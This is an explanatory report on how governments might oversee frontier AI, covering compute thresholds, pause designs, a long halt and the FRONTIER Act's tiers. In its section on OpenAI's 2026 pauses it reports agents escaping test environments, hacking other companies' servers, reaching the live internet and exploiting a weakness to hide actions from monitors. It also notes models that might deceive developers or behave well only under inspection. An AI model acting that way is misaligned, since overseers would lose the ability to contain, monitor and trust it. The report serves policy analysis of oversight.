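# How governments can control frontier AI development: the options beyond a pause

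## What governments can control at the AI frontier

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, including systems that have not yet been released. A small number of companies build it, most of them in the United States. Governments have many options between stopping this work and leaving it unregulated. They can require frontier developers (companies or public bodies that build frontier AI) to report what they are building. They can also have independent testers check developers' claims, require official approval before a release, limit how soon more capable systems appear, or order a shutdown in an emergency. Each measure applies at a particular point in a model's development, and governments can intervene at some points much more easily than at others.

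### From experiment to release

A frontier model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a large network of simple processing units. It gains its abilities through training, in which engineers run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the network and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Because developers do not write these abilities in by hand, they have to test a model to find out what it can do. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, notes that developers may at first be unaware of some of a model's capabilities (Winter and Bullock, 2026).

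Researchers begin work on a new model with small experiments, testing designs, training methods and mixtures of data before they commit to an expensive run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages and starts after these experiments, with the collection and cleaning of data. In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. Post-training then adapts the base model for use, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

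The finished model still needs other software around it: filters that block harmful requests, access to the web, and "scaffolding" that lets the model plan and carry out long tasks as an agent. The developer often uses the system inside the company first, which is called internal deployment, and then releases it to customers, either through a service it runs or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Later updates build on the existing model, so its capabilities can grow without a new pre-training run.

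| Stage | What an authority could see | What it could check | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Little, unless the developer reports its research | How much of the research AI systems do themselves | Stated kinds of experiment |
| Pre-training | Chip purchases, data centres, electricity use | The reported size of the run | The start or continuation of the run |
| Post-training and testing | Test results that the developer hands over | The same results, by testing the unreleased model again | Further training until safeguards are in place |
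| Internal deployment | Almost nothing without a reporting duty or an outsider inside the company | Records of what the system did and what it had access to | Use for stated tasks |
| Release | The product | The model, before and after launch | The launch, or a service already running |
| Updates | Changes in the product's behaviour | Whether earlier test results still hold | The update |

Release is a natural point for government checks because the developer has a finished product and a launch date. For example, a US presidential order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If the developer publishes the weights, release is also the last point of control, because an order to the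 developer cannot recall copies that other people hold. Internal deployment is the hardest stage to oversee. The public and policymakers know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, and they know least about internally deployed systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Two developments made that gap urgent in 2026, and a rule that takes effect only at release addresses neither. One was automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems. Anthropic has said that people no longer type the "large majority" of the code for its new models, Mother Jones reported. If AI also took over most of the research, a developer could use each internal model to build the next, and might go through several generations before releasing one that outsiders could examine. Researchers disagree about how much this would speed up AI development.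 The other development was a series of unauthorised actions by AI agents, including a break-in to another company's servers by OpenAI agents.

### Computing power as a measure

Pre-training leaves traces outside the company, and governments built their first rules for frontier AI around its size. The usual measure is computing power, or compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, a run needs about six operations for every weight in the model and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

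training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) estimated that leading models of the time were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training a model with 110 billion weights on that much data takes roughly 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

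Compute suited regulators well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that an authority can count it, detect it and deny access to it, and that only a few firms make the chips. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute and data used in pre-training and the resulting performance, so a regulator who knew the size of a planned run could predict roughly what kind of advance to expect. Setting a high compute threshold for regulation also exempted small companies.

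All of this assumes that capability depends mainly on the size of the training run, and that link has weakened. Better algorithms reach a given level of performance with less compute each year. "Reasoning" systems get better answers by working longer on each problem, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference, when the model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model that answers in a single pass needs 10²⁶ operations of training to reach a certain capability, while one that uses repeated attempts and longer reasoning might need only 10²⁴. The second model would fall below both the European threshold and the old American one. None of the threshold rules the paper surveys attaches any duty to inference.

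Developers can also build on models that others have trained. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, and researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

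Thresholds based on money go out of date just as quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Winter and Bullock point out that it would have been out of date within months, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes experiments and hardware, so it understates DeepSeek's total cost, but the bill still would not have covered the model.

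A compute threshold can still help an authority identify which developers deserve a closer look, because pre-training a new base model at the frontier still takes a very large number of chips. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so on its own it spreads frontier capabilities without extending them. The authority would then need to test the developers' models to find out what they can do.

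### The main actors

The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they hold most of the first-hand knowledge of the newest systems.

The US government's AI testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, with the developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the budget. The EU AI Office oversees the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

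In the United States, the binding rules so far come from the states. California requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and alert the state to critical safety issues. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027, and Illinois will require third-party audits from 2028. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by arrangement with the companies.

In October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the administration on internal controls and external auditors.

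### Seeing, understanding and deciding

An arrangement can settle who can see the work, who understands it, or who may make decisions about it without settling the other two.

Suppose a state office receives a confidential report on an unreleased model. The report includes the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks, a description of how the developer ran the tests, and a conclusion that the safeguards are adequate. To use it, someone in the office has to judge whether the tasks were hard enough, whether the testers seriously tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. If the office employs lawyers but no machine-learning engineers, the developer will have complied, but the office will just file the report and nobody in government will know any more about the danger than before.

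Although the example is invented, the weakness it illustrates is real. Winter and Bullock judge that US states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed reports securely and use them, and would leave such reporting to the federal government. Federal agencies have trouble too. Private employers can offer salaries orders of magnitude higher than the government's, and CAISSI, which gets $10 million a year, has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which has an interest in who writes the standards, but his complaint matches what others have found about hiring.

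It is just as common for an organisation to understand frontier models but have no authority over them. By May 2026 CAISI, as it was then called, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that nobody outside the developers had used. Companies frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Few public bodies have examined frontier models more closely. But the access was voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted at the time. If it found a model dangerous, it had no power to hold back the release. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position, because a developer can limit their access or choose not to use them.

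Governments can also give authority to officials whose use of it few people can check. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for which models the government should examine and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can then catch a mistake. The order is voluntary for developers, which limits the damage a mistake could do, but the same design would be much more serious in a mandatory scheme.

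### Why technical facts do not settle the matter

Even an authority with full access, excellent staff and broad legal powers would face decisions that test results can't settle. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, many of them critical, but people who accept that finding can still disagree about what to do next. Releasing the model widely helps attackers as well as the engineers who repair the flaws. Holding it back leaves many of those engineers without it. Giving it first to selected firms protects them but also puts them ahead of their competitors, and the June order has no public criteria for choosing the firms.

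Any rule will sometimes be wrong, and different mistakes harm different people. If an authority blocks a harmless model, the developer loses revenue and the public loses the model's benefits. If it allows a dangerous one, the harm may fall on people who never used the product and had no part in the decision. A stricter standard blocks more harmless models and allows fewer dangerous ones. Researchers can study how likely each mistake is, but setting the standard also requires a judgment about whose losses should weigh more, which research cannot settle.

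Winter and Bullock see no scientifically certain way to tell whether the benefits of very powerful AI will outweigh its risks. They rely instead on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run, and argue against heavy regulation for now. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who founded the group Evitable, starts from the possibility of human extinction and told Mother Jones that only a substantial pause could bring the risk down to an acceptable level. More evidence might bring the two sides closer on the odds, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should have to prove the case.

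Control over AI also gives governments power over the companies that make it. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Winter and Bullock regard this as an apparent abuse of emergency powers to punish a company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation, but they add that one might want the government to have those powers in a real emergency.

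Even the choice of whom a testing office reports to is political. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, and by November staff had been asked to report informally to an office there. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others expected the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

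## What a pause settles and what it leaves open

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training more capable models. A halt is a long-term or indefinite stop to frontier development. An official can order either without judging whether a particular model is safe, which can make them look simpler than the other options. But whoever drafts the order has to decide which activities must stop. An order to "stop developing frontier AI" would leave a developer's engineers unsure whether they could keep fine-tuning a finished model, running small experiments for the next one, or using an internal model to write code.

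The order also needs a trigger, a duration, someone to check that the developer has complied, and someone to decide when work can restart. Most proposals settle only a few of these points.

### A fixed period or a trigger

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. The letter specified what labs should pause and for how long at minimum, but it did not say how to measure "more powerful" or assign anyone to check compliance or end the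 pause.

No company stopped work in response to the open letter calling for a pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to halt their work. The letter was not binding, so its failure is weak evidence about what a legal order would achieve.

Another flaw in the six-month design was its length. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, records that the organisers could not find a participant to defend a six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Most people thought developers would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case a ban on large runs would have had little effect on them.

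Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, replaced the fixed period with a trigger. Developers would test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would do the following:

- stop training that model and similar ones
- hold back their release
- restrict access to similar models already in use
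- stop publishing related research

Other developers would then receive notice and take the same steps with their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer would contain the model, work out why it had failed and add safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the investigation. Everyone would resume only when the model met a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making that threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. One reason is that a developer could otherwise adjust the model until it just passed the tests it had failed, without removing the underlying danger.

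The scheme has four proposed versions, which differ mainly in who has authority. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself when to restart, under public pressure. Under a contract, the developers decide together and fine members that break the terms. In the third version, a shared auditor could decide instead of the developers. In the legally binding version, a regulator decides, with advice from the auditor.

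Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor was especially promising as a compromise between what would work best and what companies might accept. They also warned that the private versions could fail. An agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law, and a developer could pay the fine and carry on. If developers used different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might trigger a pause to catch up.

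Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a result has to be, or when two models are "similar", though these are the scheme's most important terms. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers of highly advanced AI should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that is easy to agree on when nobody has to name the capabilities.

### Giving all computing power to customers

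A more recent design does not require testing models. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the US government could require developers to spend all of their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. Training, large experiments and internal use of AI would all stop at once because they require computing power, but developers would keep earning money from the models they already sell.

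This makes the order much easier to check, because an inspector would only have to determine what the chips are doing, not whether one model is more powerful than another. The group thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee. It believes the government could impose the rule with little preparation, as a stopgap until officials have measures in place that let training resume at a controlled speed.

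The AI Futures Project names two ways in which progress would continue despite a pause, one of which is stockpiled training data. Developers train new models partly on material that older models generate, such as worked solutions to problems. Generating this material takes computing power, but a developer that expects a pause can generate it early and store it for later.

Developers could also get around the rule through their customers. An outside firm might use a developer's model to generate training data and sell it back, or the developer might save records of its customers' use and train on them afterwards. The group would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer records. Neither ban would affect data the developer had stockpiled before the pause.

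Engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models with less computing power during a pause. They would have a good commercial reason to do so, because each chip could then serve more customers. The same savings would help with later training. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers, a model has to produce huge numbers of attempts, so if each attempt takes less computing power, the same chips can do more training. When the order ended, the developer could therefore start from a better position than it had when the order began.

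The rule would also stop safety experiments that need the company's chips. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt them, but it expects an authority to have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable, since most projects will probably involve both. The version of the pause that is easiest to enforce therefore gives safety researchers the least access to chips.

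### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Nobody has tried these designs in full, but OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In early August, OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.

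OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and reported the restart of its largest training run in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused again in September. On September 20, an agent meant to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

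| What stopped | How long | Who decided | Who checked | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied from task to task | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI cleared each task separately |
| Announced 18 August: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI; its announcement named no outside checker | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
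| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | OpenAI; its announcement named no outside checker | New safety and security requirements |
| After 20 September: training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Until 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI, using teams of AI agents to attack its defences | Repairs to the flaws that the agents found |

OpenAI itself decided what to stop in each case and when to restart. The August measures were also narrow, because smaller training runs and tests continued. By the standard of the 2023 letter, the pauses were public but not verifiable. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

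The last pause probably stopped most of the work it covered for less than the reported 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure, which runs from the incident itself. OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and decided on the wider pause afterwards.

OpenAI used the time to add safeguards. In August it isolated risky tasks from the internet and from each other, and it extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It estimated that this monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. In late September its test agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws before it resumed, but it did not restart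 training of the model behind the incident.

Even so, OpenAI's decision to restart its largest run on 28 August looks weak in hindsight. The company restarted because its new requirements were in place, but 23 days later an agent in a training run got past the network controls. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company caught and contained the breach, which counts in favour of its monitoring. But its staff had judged their own repairs sufficient and missed a gap that one of its models then got through.

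OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would be a real condition for restarting, and a written argument helps investigators find the assumption that failed. But OpenAI admits that full safety cases are still an aspiration and will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Someone outside the company would also need to test the assumptions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the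 two groups had not verified the fixes by late October.

A voluntary pause also lasts only as long as the developer is willing to accept the consequences, which for OpenAI included what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, and withdrew a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The explanation that Axios quoted began with the case of one developer pausing to put safety measures in place. A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to overtake it. A government order covering every developer in the country would prevent this at least among domestic competitors.

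### Using the time and ending the pause

These cases support the common argument that a pause is useful only as a first step. A government has to use the pause to do something it could not have done otherwise, limit the progress that continues despite it, and know in advance what would justify a restart.

A pause could leave everyone worse off. Chips would keep getting faster and cheaper during it. When it ends, developers can put all of that extra power into their next models at once, so capabilities may jump instead of rising gradually. People in the field call this stored-up potential a "compute overhang". As Astral Codex Ten explains, gradual progress is probably safer, because engineers can find problems in weaker systems before they build much stronger ones.

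The size of the jump is uncertain. If developers lost revenue during a pause and ordered fewer chips, chipmakers might cancel factories, and less unused computing power would build up. The AI Futures Project's rule could have the opposite effect, because developers would earn money throughout and could keep buying chips, which they would switch to training as soon as the rule ended.

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to make better use of a pause by saving it until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and ending it just before rivals caught up. This is sensible in theory, but it requires a government to know how close the danger is and how large its country's lead is, and nobody can measure either very precisely. Waiting is also politically risky because, as the AI Futures Project points out, by the time everyone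 agrees that AI has reached the level chosen to trigger a pause, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

Others wanted to pause only until a regulator was ready to inspect frontier models. Such a pause has a clear purpose and a natural end, since a legislature can see whether an agency has staff, legal powers and working tests. But having these would not show that the agency's tests could catch a model that behaves well only during inspections.

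OpenAI's experience suggests that a short pause works best when there is a specific problem to fix. Engineers could close a network gap and then test the fix by attacking it. Researchers have no comparable test for whether they understand a model well enough to predict what it will do when it is much more capable, so nobody can say beforehand how long a pause for that purpose would need to last.

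### The case for a long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the danger of advanced AI, accepts that a short pause is not enough and concludes that development should stop for much longer. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance claims that developers will soon build systems better than the best humans at any task. MIRI thinks human extinction is the likely result, because developers barely understand how such systems work and have no robust way to control them. The *Summary* compares four options: an international halt, an American race for superiority, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It rejects all but the halt as too dangerous.

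MIRI would begin with an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down unsafe AI systems and projects and to confirm that no dangerous ones are running anywhere. Building it could take years, so MIRI wants governments to start before they have agreed to use it. An AI disaster might later persuade them to order a short pause, which they could use to set up a lasting, global and enforceable moratorium. Specialised AI, for instance in medicine, could continue. To enforce the moratorium, governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of better algorithms and steer leading researchers towards safer work.

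The AI Futures Project's estimates give this plan some support. The group puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would take longer than that to catch up if American companies stopped, around a year, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models and methods. A pause by the United States alone could therefore gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. But countries that tried to pause together without preparation might have to switch off most of their AI chips, since they would have no quicker way to check on each other. Even a government that never wants a permanent halt therefore has good reason to prepare an off switch.

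The plan is weaker on how the halt would end. MIRI wants development to stay frozen until people understand AI well enough to solve the safety problems with confidence, but it gives no test for this and does not say who would judge it. A long halt would also become harder to enforce each year. Astral Codex Ten notes that training methods keep improving and ordinary computers keep getting faster, so authorities that began by watching large data centres might eventually have to restrict laptops. Limits on publishing research would slow this but probably not prevent it. For this reason, most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary, though some thought a total stop might gain a few decades.

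The appeal of a halt also depends on what people expect to happen without advanced AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or severe social decline within a century at more than 50% if nobody ever builds advanced AI. He therefore preferred short, carefully designed pauses to a permanent ban. MIRI's estimate of the danger from AI is far higher, which makes a delay of decades easy to justify. These estimates are personal judgments that no experiment has tested.

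### Objections to pausing at all

Some critics reject even a short pause. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that research would move to countries that had not joined, and that companies would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She also predicted that safety researchers would have to wait for government approval, and that pressure from countries that were catching up would force a hurried restart. The loophole objection has held up well, because an order based on the size of GPT-4 would have missed many of the gains that developers later made by letting models reason for longer. The AI Futures Project's rule avoids that loophole by covering all of a developer's computing power, but this also stops safety experiments, another harm that Belrose predicted.

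Rivalry with China is the most common reason for thinking that a pause could not last. An opinion article in Mint argued in October 2026 that a pause has little hope of lasting while the United States and China each fear falling behind. The AI Futures Project replies that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal, and that the United States could speed up again if its lead ran out. But the one-year figure is the group's own estimate, and a government that relied on it would need good intelligence about Chinese progress.

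Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, was more worried that a pause would never end. He pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to safety rules so strict that nuclear plant construction almost stopped for decades. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, doubted that governments would keep a restriction once everyone agreed it was no longer needed.

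Barnett's examples and OpenAI's pauses went wrong in opposite directions, probably because different parties decided when to resume. A developer loses money every day it waits, so it has a motive to accept its own repairs too quickly. Officials take the blame if they lift a ban and an accident follows, but few people notice the benefits a ban prevents. A pause order that expires on a fixed date may let work restart before anyone has fixed the problem, while one that stays in force until an official lifts it may continue long after the problem is gone.

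## Choosing which developers and activities the rules cover

A government has to say which companies must comply with its rules, whether it orders a pause or only asks for a yearly report. Legislators can decide this by the computing power used to develop a model, by what the model can do in tests, by what people use it for, or by the size of the company that builds it. Most of the recent American laws and bills on frontier AI combine computing power with company size. If the rules leave out a company they should cover, regulators will find it hard to notice, because companies that aren't covered usually have no duty to report what they are building.

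### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the easiest measure to apply in advance, because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it and know whether the rules will apply. But developers can now make models more capable through distillation and longer reasoning, so two equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

A capability test measures danger more directly than a threshold based on compute or money. The June 2026 presidential order takes this approach with classified benchmarks, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. A developer that makes little effort to find a dangerous ability may miss it and escape duties that a better test would have triggered. A capability rule therefore also needs a simpler rule,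 based on compute or money, to determine who must run the tests.

Use-based rules apply when someone uses AI for a specified purpose. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a notice-based law, which the privacy group EPIC criticised for removing many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Use-based rules suit harms like unfair hiring because the employer knows far more about the applicants and the job than the model's developer does. They do little about a model that breaks out of a test environment before it has any customers.

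The remaining option is to regulate the company. If it spends enough on AI, the authority would apply duties to its work as a whole.

### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should mainly target companies. They say a rule about one model's training misses part of the danger, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and their risks depend partly on that software and on the computing power that runs them. The criteria in such a rule also go out of date, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could easily keep them current.

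Rules on how AI is used can also limit developers' freedom to experiment. If every customer faces high compliance costs, fewer will adopt AI, and developers will lose business. Such rules may also fail to address the risks most specific to frontier systems, such as a model that deceives its developer during training.

Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company may fail to protect its secret training methods, or an employee may sabotage the systems that keep its models safe. A rule that covers the company can address both. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change quickly. They suggest covering companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, is above a set level. By their count, five to ten American firms were building frontier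 systems in 2025. They would still keep some rules about models and uses, but rely on them less.

The strongest objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can now copy or adapt a strong model for very little money. The rules would then not cover that company, however dangerous its product was. Spending, like compute, is also only a proxy for danger, and as training becomes cheaper, thresholds based on either will cover fewer of the dangerous models.

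That justifies keeping some rules for models and uses, but it does little to favor a compute threshold, which would miss the same cheap copy. Distillation only spreads existing abilities, so new ones will usually appear first at a company that spends heavily. An authority that watches those companies should get some warning before the abilities spread. The warning may be short, given the AI Futures Project's estimate that the American lead over China is a matter of months.

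A spending test on its own would also cover companies that spend billions on narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars. Legislators can avoid this by applying the test only to companies that have trained a large general-purpose model.

### Thresholds in current laws and bills

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach.

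California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures. A Utah bill that died in the state's senate in 2026 also used them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is also a frontier safety law.

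The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has the most elaborate scheme. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would sort developers into three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below. A new Commerce Department office, overseen by an Under Secretary for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and receive developers' reports.

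| Tier | Training compute | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum | A public report at release; reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety plan, a yearly audit and registration |
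| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill requires a company to meet both financial tests to enter either upper tier. It counts the company's affiliates together with it and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. An earlier, simpler draft from June defined large developers by revenue above $500 million, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

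AI development spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, and a company cannot lower the figure by recording a cost as an investment in its accounts. The list does not include running finished models for customers. Many developers use the same chips for training and for serving customers, so they would have to divide the cost of those chips between the two. A company near a threshold would have a reason to assign as much of that cost as possible to serving customers.

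### Three invented firms

An example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Alder is an established company that sells AI services worldwide. Over the past 36 months it earned $40 billion, including $18 billion last year, and spent $30 billion on AI development. Its latest model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

Birch is a laboratory with rich investors and no products. It spent $12 billion over the same period and earned nothing. It used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its model, which only its own researchers use.

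Cedar has 30 employees and earns $10 million a year. It downloaded an open model that another company had trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuned it with less than 1% of that amount, and now sells it to employers to screen job applicants.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the original developer's training counts |
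| Dangerous capability in tests | Depends on the results | Covered only if someone tests the internal model | Depends on the results |
| Use in hiring | Covered only for hiring products | Not covered | Covered |
| Company spending above an illustrative $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Covered | Probably not covered while the model stays in-house | Not covered |
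| California and New York, heaviest duties | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, bottom tier | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

Birch spends more than enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, but it has no revenue, so it does not reach even the middle tier. As a frontier developer in the bottom tier, it would have to publish a report when it released a model, but it has no plans to release one. It would also have to report serious incidents, so the authority might first hear of Birch's model after such an incident.

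Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, said that tying coverage to large AI investments would spare smaller innovators, in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. The spending test does this on its own, because no small start-up spends $10 billion in three years. The top tier's revenue test removes only companies that spend at least that much and earn $5 billion or less, as Birch does.

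Revenue is easier to verify than AI spending because companies already report it for tax and accounting purposes. That would justify using revenue as a rough substitute for spending, but the bill requires companies to calculate both.

If Birch began selling its model and made $200 million a month in sales, it would enter the middle tier almost at once but would take more than two years to pass the $5 billion needed for the top tier. If another company controlled Birch, that company's revenue could also count towards the total, but the revenue of investors with small stakes and no control would not.

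Replacing "and" with "or" would bring Birch into the top tier, but it would also bring in a large bank that trained a single model above 10²⁶ operations, even if the bank spent little else on AI. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the other two would work better, because it would cover Birch but not the bank.

Cedar's position is uncertain for a different reason. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the other company's run counts towards Cedar's total, Cedar would count as having built a frontier model after a few days of cheap work. The more natural reading is probably that each developer counts only its own training, but the bill should make this explicit. Under European guidance, a firm that modifies another company's model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if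 the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A rule on hiring software would cover Cedar in any case, and it would address the harm its product is most likely to cause.

### Naming internal deployment

Laws often attach duties to "deployment", which can exclude internal use like Birch's. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under this definition, a developer whose own staff use a model to write code or run experiments has not deployed it, however many copies are running. A duty that begins at deployment would therefore start only after the developer had finished its riskiest internal work.

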